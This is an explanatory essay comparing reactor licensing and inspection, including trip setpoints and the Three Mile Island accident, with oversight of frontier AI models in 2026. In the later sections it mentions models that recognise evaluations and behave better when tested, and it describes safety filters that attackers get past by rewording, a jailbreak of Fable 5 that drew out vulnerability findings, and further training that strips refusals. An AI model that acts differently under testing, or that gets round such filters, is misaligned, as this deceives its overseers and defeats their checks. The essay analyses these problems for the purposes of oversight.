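# Inspecting Reactors and Inspecting AI Models: What Licensing Oversight Can Measure

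## Licensing and inspecting reactors and AI models: the background

A licence is legal permission to operate something under certain conditions, and the authority that grants it can suspend or withdraw it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, licenses civilian nuclear reactors and inspects them for as long as they run. No agency has that role for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. In 2026, however, the federal government began to control the release of a few of these models by other means, and members of Congress proposed several versions of a formal regime.

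A licensing body decides whether to allow operation, then checks that the conditions of the permission still hold. For a reactor, the decision can take years, while NRC staff review the company's design and safety analysis. The checking lasts far longer, because a first operating licence runs for up to 40 years and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time. The American argument about AI has mostly concerned who may release which model, and when. Checking a model after its release has had less attention, and because inspectors need something to inspect, this is where nuclear practice is hardest to copy.

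### How a power reactor works

A power reactor produces heat to make steam. The fuel is uranium, in ceramic pellets stacked inside long, thin metal tubes. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Operators control this chain reaction partly with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods all the way in stops the reaction within seconds.

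The coolant, which is ordinary water in US commercial plants, carries heat away from the fuel. In the more common of the two American designs, pressure about 150 times that of the atmosphere keeps this water from boiling. It heats a second loop of water, which turns to steam and drives a turbine.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. In the first moments after a shutdown, they give off 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power, which in a large plant is around 200 megawatts. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and can melt, so much of reactor safety consists of keeping water over the fuel. Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment, a thick, sealed building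 of steel and concrete that should hold in whatever gets past the other two.

Two features of a reactor make it easier to inspect. The danger depends on a fairly small number of physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and water level, and engineers know a good deal about how each of them leads to damage. The plant is also a single object in a known place. Inspectors return in large part because the plant wears out, as metal corrodes, valves stick and seals leak.

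### How a developer makes and runs an AI model

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers together with a program that does arithmetic on them. The numbers are called weights, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as the statistical parameters behind a model's core behaviour. The weights start out mostly random, and a training program adjusts them automatically. It feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or other models rate highly, as well as correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. The finished model may be able to find flaws in software even though no engineer wrote code for that ability.

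The developer is the company that trains and runs the model, and it would hold the licence. To deploy a model, the developer loads the weights onto servers and lets users send requests through an app or a programming interface. It usually also adds software that gives the model standing instructions, blocks some requests, and monitors for misuse.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. An inspector who examined only the underlying model, and not the safeguards or access rules, could not tell the two products apart.

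Developers and their customers also run models as agents. A program passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser, a code runner or an email account, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent can therefore do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone reads the log of its actions, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it.

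Unlike reactor parts, which corrode, a model's weights stay the same after release unless the developer trains the model further. But the tools, filters and users around the model change, users discover new tricks, and the developer may replace the whole model within months. Weights are also a file that someone can copy, which is not possible with a working reactor. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

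It is also less obvious when an AI model starts operating. A reactor starts when its operators load fuel and begin the chain reaction. A developer's staff may use a model inside the company well before its public release, so a regime that begins at release would miss any earlier internal use.

### Three kinds of evidence

An inspector of either technology can draw on three kinds of evidence. *Measured state* is a reading taken from the reactor or model as it runs, such as coolant temperature. A *test result* records what happened when someone deliberately made the system perform, for example by starting an emergency pump that normally stands idle. *Records of how the operator works* include maintenance logs, staff training files, and reports of faults and the company's response to them.

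Reactor inspection uses all of these, and each covers gaps in the others. Gauge readings are little help in predicting whether an idle pump will start when needed, so the plant's staff test it on a schedule. A successful test is only moderate evidence that the pump will start a few days later, so the inspector also reads the repair history. Measured state has a special role because a reactor's licence sets numerical limits on it. If the pressure exceeds its limit, the operator and the regulator can look at the same reading. They may disagree about the cause or whether the gauge was faulty, but the licence already specifies what counts as too high.

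For AI models, nearly all the evidence consists of test results and records. Developers, government institutes and outside firms give a model tasks or prompts and score what it does, which is called a behavioural test or an evaluation. They also read the developer's records of its own procedures.

Developers can measure a great deal about their AI models, but there is no accepted way to link those measurements to harm. A developer can read every weight in its model exactly, whereas a plant operator cannot measure every atom in a pressure vessel. The developer can also count requests, refusals and computing time in as much detail as it likes. But while engineers can work out roughly what happens to a reactor's fuel when the water level drops by a given amount, nobody can yet identify a value in a model's weights beyond which the model will help an attacker. Interpretability, a set of methods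 for using a model's weights and internal activity to work out what it is computing, is an attempt to build this link, but it is still immature.

### The law in December 2026

No US statute requires a developer to hold a licence for a frontier AI model. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

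Stronger proposals have followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were pending in early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

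Other measures provide some oversight of AI models, though none is an American licence. Some state laws and the EU's AI Act require developers to report serious incidents. The EU Act also lets the European Commission inspect models, and several companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

The nearest thing to federal oversight began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing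 it to other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House repeated the point on social media the same day, saying that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). A second article in Just Security explains that the order could not have created a permit scheme by itself, because the administration would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

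Some readers still saw the beginnings of a licensing system in the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous threshold is just what a mandatory regime would need. That argument is reasonable, but the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities and yields the kind of test results developers already produce. The order's access period also ends before release, and Section 3 has no provision for examining a model again once people are using it.

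### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after the signing, the government took a much blunter approach with an export control order that barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after launching them.

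The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested other models, found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and argued that the researchers' finding was minor. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had to rely almost entirely on the company's account.

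Anthropic then trained a new filter. By the company's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about whether a test result was bad enough to justify a recall. Anthropic conceded that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. The company has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, including how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works for. Such scores would help, though each would still be somebody's judgement.

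The Commerce Department attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

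At the government's request, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June to only a small group of partners. It held the wider launch until the administration approved it in July.

### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had argued this at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote there that no single step creates a licensing regime but that together they amount to one, because the administration now decides what standards the models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. In his view, what happened to Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, so the programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be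 Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June, before Commerce had lifted the controls.

The order's disclaimer, the absence of any statute, and OpenAI's formal agreement to the request all count against this. The disclaimer is weaker than it looks, because it limits only how Section 3 of the order may be read, and Commerce used export controls rather than that section. Anthropic's position after 30 June is close to holding a licence in the ordinary sense, since the company may offer its models on conditions and the government may withdraw its permission.

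The arrangement contains nothing an inspector could use. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, and Conner notes that even which models it covers remains an open question. The conditions in Lutnick's letter are public in outline, but they are promises about conduct. An inspector can measure whether a reactor's pressure is within its limit, but has no comparable way to measure whether a company has been "proactive" about security risks.

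Suppose Congress passed one of the pending bills and a developer obtained a licence for a model. The model has been in use for eight months with no known problems, and no new version is due. At a nuclear plant, an inspector on a day like that has gauges to read, a pump test to watch and a logbook to go through. What would an inspector look at for the model?

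## What a reactor's instruments measure and how the limits are set

One gauge in a reactor's control room shows the coolant pressure. The pressure limit in the licence is a good example of what a nuclear inspector works with, because anyone with the right training can check each step from the physics to the limit.

### From the strength of steel to a safety limit

The water in a reactor pushes outward on the steel vessel and stretches the metal. For a cylinder, the stress in the wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. A large American vessel has an inner radius of about 86 inches and a wall about 8.5 inches thick, so the stress is about ten times the pressure. In laboratory tests, this kind of steel begins to stretch permanently at around 50,000 pounds per square inch (psi) at room temperature, and at somewhat less when hot. By this rough estimate,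 the vessel would begin to deform permanently at a water pressure a little under 5,000 psi.

The legal limit is much lower. The common pressurised-water plants have a design pressure of 2,500 psi, measured from a vacuum, and the engineering code allows 10 per cent more for short periods, or 2,750. The plant's gauges read zero at atmospheric pressure, so they show this as 2,735. That is the safety limit at the Salem plant in New Jersey, according to the Salem Study System's *TS 2.0 — Safety Limits and LSSS*, an unofficial set of draft study notes. Plants of this type normally run at about 2,235 on the same gauges.

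If the pressure goes over the limit while Salem is running, its operators have one hour to lower it and put the plant in hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped and the water still hot. If the plant is already shut down, they have five minutes to lower the pressure. The shorter deadline makes sense because the steel may be colder in a shut-down plant, and cold steel cracks more easily.

Every operating licence contains limits like this one. Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Technical specifications*, requires them and is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Technical specifications are the detailed operating rules attached to a licence, and they come from the plant's own safety analysis. In an NRC example, if the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 psi, the specification limits pressure to 1,325 psi. When a reactor exceeds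 a safety limit, the company must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause, and wait for permission to restart.

Very few quantities have safety limits. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), a template for one manufacturer's reactors, has just two headings for them. One covers coolant pressure. The other covers protection of the fuel, and at Salem that limit is a chart that combines the reactor's power with the pressure and temperature of the coolant.

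### How engineers choose the trip setting

Section 50.36 also requires automatic equipment to correct a problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. For high pressure, the main protection is an automatic trip, which drops the control rods into the core. Engineers choose the pressure that triggers the trip.

Engineers first allow for delay, because pressure keeps rising for a few seconds after the trip signal while the rods fall and heat stored in the fuel reaches the water. They simulate the worst pressure surges, assume that the trip occurs at a particular pressure, and check that the peak stays below the safety limit. This assumed trip pressure is the analytical limit. Suppose it is 2,400 psi.

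They then allow for the instruments, which may read low. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by 20 psi, the electronics can drift by 15 psi between checks, and the equipment that technicians use to calibrate them can be off by 10 psi. Adding these gives 45 psi, but all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst, in the same direction, at the same moment. If the errors are independent, engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root:

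√(20² + 15² + 10²) = √725 ≈ 27 psi

The trip setting must therefore be no higher than 2,400 − 27 = 2,373 psi. If it were much lower, ordinary fluctuations around 2,235 psi could shut the plant down unnecessarily. The 27 psi allowance is right only if the three errors are independent. If something pushed them all the same way, the allowance would have to be the full 45 psi, and the setting could be no higher than 2,355 psi.

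The licence also contains *limiting conditions for operation*, which set the minimum performance required of equipment for the plant to keep running. Some cover process readings. For example, operators must keep the pressure within the range that the accident analysis used as its starting point. Others cover the instruments. If a pressure sensor fails, operators must follow the remedy in the specifications, usually within a set number of hours, or shut down the reactor.

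Section 50.36 also requires regular tests and calibration. Typically, operators compare the pressure readings with one another every shift, and technicians inject test signals every few months. About every 18 months, technicians recalibrate each sensor by disconnecting it from the coolant, applying a known pressure from a reference device, and adjusting the output until it matches. A laboratory has checked that device against a more accurate one, in a chain of comparisons that leads back to a national standard. The records show an inspector how far each sensor had drifted. If the electronics drifted by 25 psi instead of the assumed 15, the calculation behind the trip setting was wrong.

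### Four channels and a shared fault

Many plants have four separate pressure channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, in case one fails. The reactor trips when any two of them read above the setting. A single faulty sensor therefore can't shut the plant down, as it could if one high reading were enough, or block a trip, as it could if all four were needed. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing while the other three protect the plant.

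Suppose each channel fails to respond 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The trip then fails only if at least three channels fail together. There are four ways for exactly three to fail, each with a probability of 0.01³ × 0.99, and one way for all four to fail, with a probability of 0.01⁴. The total is about 0.000004, or four failures in a million demands, compared with 10,000 in a million for a single channel.

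However, a technician may calibrate all four sensors with the same faulty reference device, or all four channels may run software with the same bug. Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables every channel. The trip then fails at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the time, or 500 times in a million. That is more than a hundred times as often as if the channels failed independently, and adding a fifth channel of the same kind would barely help.

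Designers reduce this risk with separate cables, rooms and power supplies, and sometimes with a backup trip that works on a different principle. The NRC's general design criteria, which CustomsMobile reproduces, have separate headings for the protection system's reliability and testability, its independence and its failure modes. The 5 per cent affects the answer more than any other number in the calculation, but it is also the least certain, because shared failures are too rare for anyone to measure it well.

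### Limits on things no gauge shows

Commercial plants do not normally have thermometers on the fuel cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel pellets. Operators can read the temperature of the water, but the rules for cladding temperature rely on calculation.

The cladding is a zirconium alloy that reacts with steam when very hot. The metal absorbs oxygen and becomes brittle, and the reaction releases hydrogen and more heat. If emergency cooling water then hits the hot cladding, the cladding can shatter and spill fuel out of the regular arrangement that lets water flow between the rods. The legal limits on temperature and oxidation are meant to keep the core in a shape that water can cool.

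Section 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*) requires companies to calculate what would happen if the reactor lost its coolant, including through a complete break of the largest pipe. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,204°C), and the calculated oxidation must not exceed 17 per cent of the cladding's original thickness. In a typical tube, that oxidation limit is about a tenth of a millimetre. Other criteria limit the amount of hydrogen generated and require long-term cooling.

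The evidence for all of this comes from a computer model, not from instruments an inspector can read in the control room. The company must either compare the model with experiments, allowing for uncertainty, or build it using a conservative method set out in the regulations. If the company finds an error in the model, it needs to correct the calculation, much as it would correct a sensor that had drifted. If the error changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, the company must report it within 30 days.

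A precise limit can still be wrong, and the science behind it can change faster than the regulation. In 2014, the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed new criteria because researchers had found further ways for cladding to become brittle. Twelve years later, the 2,200°F and 17 per cent figures were still in section 50.46. The NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95* examines a 2009 petition from Mark Leyse, who argued that the temperature limit was not cautious enough. A Federal Register notice describes a later petition to replace both figures with a different measure.

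### Core damage frequency

Core damage frequency, the figure that best sums up a reactor's safety, depends even less directly on instrument readings. It is the estimated yearly probability that the fuel is seriously damaged, and analysts calculate it by working through the possible accidents. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps then fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the backup fails once in 10, that sequence would damage the core once in 10 million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of many such sequences, using plant records where available and judgement or further models elsewhere.

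In July 2026, the NRC proposed relying more on this figure by letting companies use it to show that some plant changes do not need prior approval. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, lists the thresholds. A change could add no more than 5 in 10 million to the yearly core damage frequency, and the total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. No plant will run long enough to confirm an increase that small. The committee noted that the approach raises questions about the quality and uncertainty of the risk models, but it considered today's risk assessments more mature than the early ones.

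Estimates for large pipe breaks have the same problem, because almost none have occurred. The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, reports that plants have had only a few ruptures in the pressure boundary, all of them small. Operating records show how often pipes crack, thin or leak, but estimating how often this damage leads to a break requires a model. To check its older estimates, the NRC ran new fracture calculations, compared operating records from before and after 2005, and consulted experts again. The results supported the old figures, but the only outside experts were two people who had taken part in the original exercise.

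Those estimates also assume that technicians keep inspecting the pipes, for example once every ten years. The NRC acknowledges that it does not know how longer gaps between inspections would affect the predicted break rates. Its proposal would therefore require companies that use the new pipe-break rules to inspect a sample of welds in the largest pipes, partly to catch kinds of damage that the models omit. Technicians find cracks and corrosion by examining the metal with cameras and ultrasonic probes. A pressure gauge can read normally while the steel corrodes, as happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

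### What the 2026 rules would change

The July proposal would add an optional alternative to section 50.46, numbered 50.46a. Section 50.46 would keep the 2,200°F and oxidation figures, but under 50.46a they would appear in guidance instead, and a company could try to justify different ones. Companies that chose 50.46a would still have to show that the fuel stays coolable. For the largest and least likely pipe breaks, they could use a best estimate without allowing for uncertainty. For smaller breaks, they would still have to show a 95 per cent probability of meeting the criteria.

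The NRC's proposal would also let companies suggest alternatives to numerical criteria for quantities such as temperature, pressure and dose, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The advisory committee supported the idea but warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new safety weaknesses.

The structure in section 50.36 was still in force in July 2026. The proposed section 50.46a depends on it because companies would have to check whether the extra equipment they count on in a large pipe break belongs in the technical specifications. Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, also requires operating limits. *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) reported the completion of Part 53 in March.

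None of the July changes had taken effect by late October. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a narrower rule on reusing government test data as the first major reactor rule to become final under President Trump's May 2025 order on nuclear regulation. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the order's deadline for final rules as 18 months, which ended in November 2026. In July, the NRC's chairman said he was aiming for around the end of the year or early 2027. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reported a second broad proposal in September, which would cover both existing and new plants.

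If the July proposal is adopted, the NRC will depend more on companies' models and less on numbers written into law. That will make nuclear oversight a little more like AI oversight, but the reactor models are based on decades of experiments with steel, steam and fuel.

### What an AI model's numbers can tell an inspector

As an AI model processes text, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. The developer can record all of them as exactly as it can read the weights, without relying on sensors that can drift or having to inspect radioactive pipework. An AI inspector working inside a developer would therefore have much better access than a nuclear inspector.

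The link from these numbers to harm is missing, and simple limits on the weights would not supply it. An engineer could reorder the internal units within each layer of a model, moving their connections with them, and nearly every number in the file would change position. The model would still give the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a limit on the number in any particular position would be useless. Limiting how much the weights may change would not help either, because a short round of further training can remove a model's refusals while altering its weights only slightly.

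Patterns across many activations are more promising, and interpretability researchers look for ones that correspond to recognisable ideas. Suppose they found a pattern that appears whenever a model is working on explosives. It would appear whether the user was a chemistry teacher or a bomb-maker. To set a safety limit on it, the regulator would need to know how strong the pattern can get before somebody is likely to be hurt, and no accepted theory provides that number.

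AI developers have filters that resemble a reactor trip. Such a filter, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, scores a request and blocks it if the score is too high. Developers could copy a lot of reactor practice by testing the filter regularly, measuring its errors, and running several filters side by side.

But developers can't calculate a filter's setpoint the same way. The 2,373 psi came from subtracting instrument error from an analytical limit, and nobody has worked out what filter score corresponds to damage. Developers also have no reference device that supplies a known amount of danger, so they check filters against examples that people or other models have labelled, and the check is only as good as the labels. Voting would help less than it does in a reactor, where pressure sensors rarely share a fault, because attackers deliberately look for wording that gets past every filter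 at once.

### How much of the difference is secrecy

Secrecy is probably not the main reason AI models lack a safety limit, though it is reasonable to suspect that regulators would do better if developers showed them more. Several companies release the weights of capable models for anyone to download, so outside researchers can read every number and record every activation, yet these models still have no such limit. Developers of private models can see everything in them and have not produced a limit for their own use either.

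Secrecy still matters for the other kinds of evidence, because outsiders can read a company's test results, incident logs and records of internal use only if the company shares them. Secrecy may also be slowing the search for a theory, because outside researchers cannot check whether their findings from published models also hold for the most capable private ones. Nuclear engineers got their cladding limits from experiments whose results other people could examine and dispute.

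Core damage frequency is itself the output of a model that nobody can fully check, but people can test many of the model's parts. A laboratory can heat a piece of cladding in steam, and a plant can count how often its pumps fail to start. Someone who doubts the final figure can point to the input they think is wrong. An AI model has no agreed list of parts whose failure rates add up to a probability of harm.

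So the main difference where measured limits are concerned seems to be the lack of a theory connecting measurements to safety, and more openness would not supply one. Such a theory would also need more steps for AI than it did for the pressure vessel. It would have to connect the numbers inside a model to what the model does, and then to what people do with the result. Even with a perfect account of how a model wrote a piece of code, an inspector would not know whether the person who asked for it meant to repair a system or break into one.

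## The Three Mile Island valve light and indicators that measure the wrong thing

On 28 March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, even though the pressure gauges were working and the automatic trip stopped the chain reaction within seconds. The operators had relied on several proxy indicators, which measure something that usually accompanies the quantity of interest rather than the quantity itself. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident was the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

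### The valve sticks open

The reactor was running at 97 per cent of full power when the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped at 36 seconds after 4 am. In the steam generators, the coolant transfers its heat to the second loop of water. With no fresh water arriving in that loop, the coolant grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened at 2,255 psi to let out some of the steam, as designed. The control rods dropped into the core eight seconds after the pumps stopped.

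The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank holding water with steam above it, which controls the coolant's pressure. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

The valve opened when an electromagnet called a solenoid received power, and the valve's light in the control room showed only whether the solenoid had power. When the control system cut the power, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had installed the light the year before, after an incident in which the valve opened and the control room had no indication of its position.

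The operators made a similar mistake about the steam generators. Three emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the ones that stopped, and an operator saw that they were running. He missed two other lights, one hidden by a maintenance tag, that showed a closed valve on each of the two lines from the pumps. The pumps were therefore delivering no water. Another eight minutes passed before Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, opened the valves. The delay did little damage in itself, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

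### Why the water level rose as the reactor lost water

Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure triggered the emergency core cooling pumps, which began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw that the water level in the pressuriser was already high and still rising.

In normal operation, the reactor and its pipes are full of water, so the level in the pressuriser shows how much water the whole system holds. The reactor vessel had no level gauge of its own because, as the NRC explains, designers saw no need for one when the vessel was always full.

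Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,155 psi, it boils at about 647°F, so coolant at 580°F, roughly the temperature that morning, is 67 degrees below boiling. At 1,300 psi the boiling point is about 579°F, and the same water turns to steam. The coolant reached its boiling point five and a half minutes into the accident. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed a high water level in the pressuriser while the reactor below was emptying.

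The operators' training made this worse, because it had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely. Without the cushion of steam, they would struggle to control the pressure. So about two and a half minutes after the emergency cooling started, the other control room operator, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and cut the flow from the second to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also began draining coolant through another pipe.

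In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity and an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps had been supplying about three times that much before Frederick turned them down, so the stuck valve would have been a minor problem if the crew had left the pumps alone.

Soon after 5 am, the four large pumps that circulated the coolant began to shake because steam was passing through them. The operators switched off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to prevent damage. With nothing forcing water through the core, the top of the core was left above the water and overheated. At 6:22 somebody closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line, and stopped the leak after 2 hours and 22 minutes. Witnesses disagree about whose idea it was. The crew did not restore the full flow of emergency cooling for almost another hour.

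### Readings that pointed to the leak

The operators had other evidence, most directly the temperature in the pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in that pipe indicated an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. But one of the valves on the pressuriser had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, was used to readings of around 198°F. He thought the higher reading that morning came from heat left over after the relief valve had opened briefly.

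Zewe had also been given the wrong temperature for the relief valve. He testified three years later in a lawsuit that the plant's owners had brought against Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Continued deposition of GPU Nuclear Corporation, by William H. Zewe* (1982), he recalls asking a colleague named Bryan for the temperatures at the relief valve and two neighbouring safety valves. Bryan told him that all three were around 230°F. Zewe later found on the computer printout that the relief valve was at 283°F and the other two were at 211°F and 218°F.

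The 65-degree gap matters more than the individual readings. Zewe could blame an old leak or leftover heat for a warm pipe, but he would have found it harder to explain why one pipe was so much hotter than the two beside it. Bryan removed that clue when he rounded the readings. Zewe's memory may not be fully reliable, since he was describing his own decisions years later, and he insisted that he had not suspected an open valve when he asked.

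At 4:11 an alarm indicated water in the sump, the pit at the bottom of the containment building. Frederick learned that the water was more than six feet deep but did not know where it had come from. He recommended turning off the sump pumps, in case the water was radioactive. At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than normal, which suggested steam in the core. Temperature and pressure were also rising inside the containment building, so the crew turned on the fans.

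The shaking pumps were another clue. Zewe testified that he checked them against a chart of safe pressures and temperatures, and that the plant was at the limit or slightly past it. Such charts exist because water damages pumps when it starts to boil inside them. He correctly read the result as a warning about the pumps, but it was also evidence that the coolant was close to boiling.

Each reading could have had a cause other than a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four such readings appears in one in five shutdowns without a leak, and that their causes are unrelated. All four would then appear together in only one in 625 of those shutdowns. The crew dealt with the readings one at a time, in a room where more than 100 alarms had sounded within minutes. Faust later told investigators that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

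### The instruments the NRC required

The NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records the most obvious fix. Every company that held or wanted an operating licence had to show the positions of its relief and safety valves in the control room. The NRC set out the details in NUREG-0737 in November 1980. The signal had to come from a detector on the valve itself or from a reliable sign of flow in the discharge pipe. Many plants fitted sensors that pick up the vibration of escaping steam.

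The same document called for a continuous display of the margin to boiling, which, as calculated above, is the boiling point at the measured pressure minus the measured temperature. The operators at Three Mile Island had gauges for both pressure and temperature and could have consulted printed tables, but nothing in the control room did the subtraction for them. A displayed margin that fell from 67°F to zero within six minutes would have been hard to mistake for a sign of too much water in the system.

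Plants also had to improve the instruments that detect inadequate core cooling, which came to include gauges for the water level in the reactor vessel and better thermometers just above the fuel. Three Mile Island already had thermometers there, but its computer printed question marks for any temperature above 700°F. On the morning of the accident, technicians read some of the thermometers by hand. They found values above 2,000°F and a few that were implausibly low, and managers distrusted all the readings.

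The new instruments still measure only indirectly what operators want to know. A thermometer above the core measures the temperature of the steam there, not the fuel, and a position detector can slip out of adjustment. The new instruments are better than the old ones because they keep working in accident conditions and fail for different reasons from the equipment they monitor. The NRC also lists changes to operator training and staffing among its main reforms, which seems right, since the crew had enough readings to find the leak without new hardware.

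### A command taken for a state

The valve light showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators read it as showing the valve's position. A count of alarms from an AI developer's safety filter is easy to misread in the same way.

Ninety alarms in a day mean only that ninety requests scored high enough for the filter to block them. The count doesn't measure whether the people who sent them got the help they wanted anyway, perhaps by rewording the request or using another company's model. If someone fails four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt, the count rises by four and the filter appears to have succeeded four times.

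The number of alarms can even fall as misuse rises. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day and the filter catches 90, so 10 get through. Then they discover a wording that usually works and make 500 attempts a day, of which the filter catches 50. Alarms have fallen from 90 to 50, while successful attacks have risen from 10 to 450. An inspector who saw only the alarm count could reasonably conclude that misuse had dropped by nearly half.

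To find out what the filter misses, somebody has to look at the requests it let through or send it harmful requests on purpose, much as reactor technicians inject test signals into a pressure channel. But reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy, and test requests show only how the filter handles attacks the testers thought of.

### A correlate that fails in an accident

In normal operation, the pressuriser level was a good guide to the amount of water in the reactor because the reactor was full. George Kunder, an engineer who arrived at about 4:45 am, told investigators that he had never seen a high level and low pressure together. More experience of normal operation would only have increased the crew's confidence in the gauge.

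If an AI model refuses 980 of the 1,000 harmful prompts on a fixed list, its refusal rate is 98 per cent. That figure depends on whether a grader, often another AI model, labelled each reply a refusal. It is probably some evidence of how the model treats people who make similar requests in plain language. An attacker's requests are different because the attacker tries to avoid resembling anything on the list. The Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 were looking for this kind of gap.

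The correlation can also fail without an attacker. If the developer trains the model on the same 1,000 prompts, the rate may rise to 100 per cent while the model remains just as easy to trick with other wording. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better.

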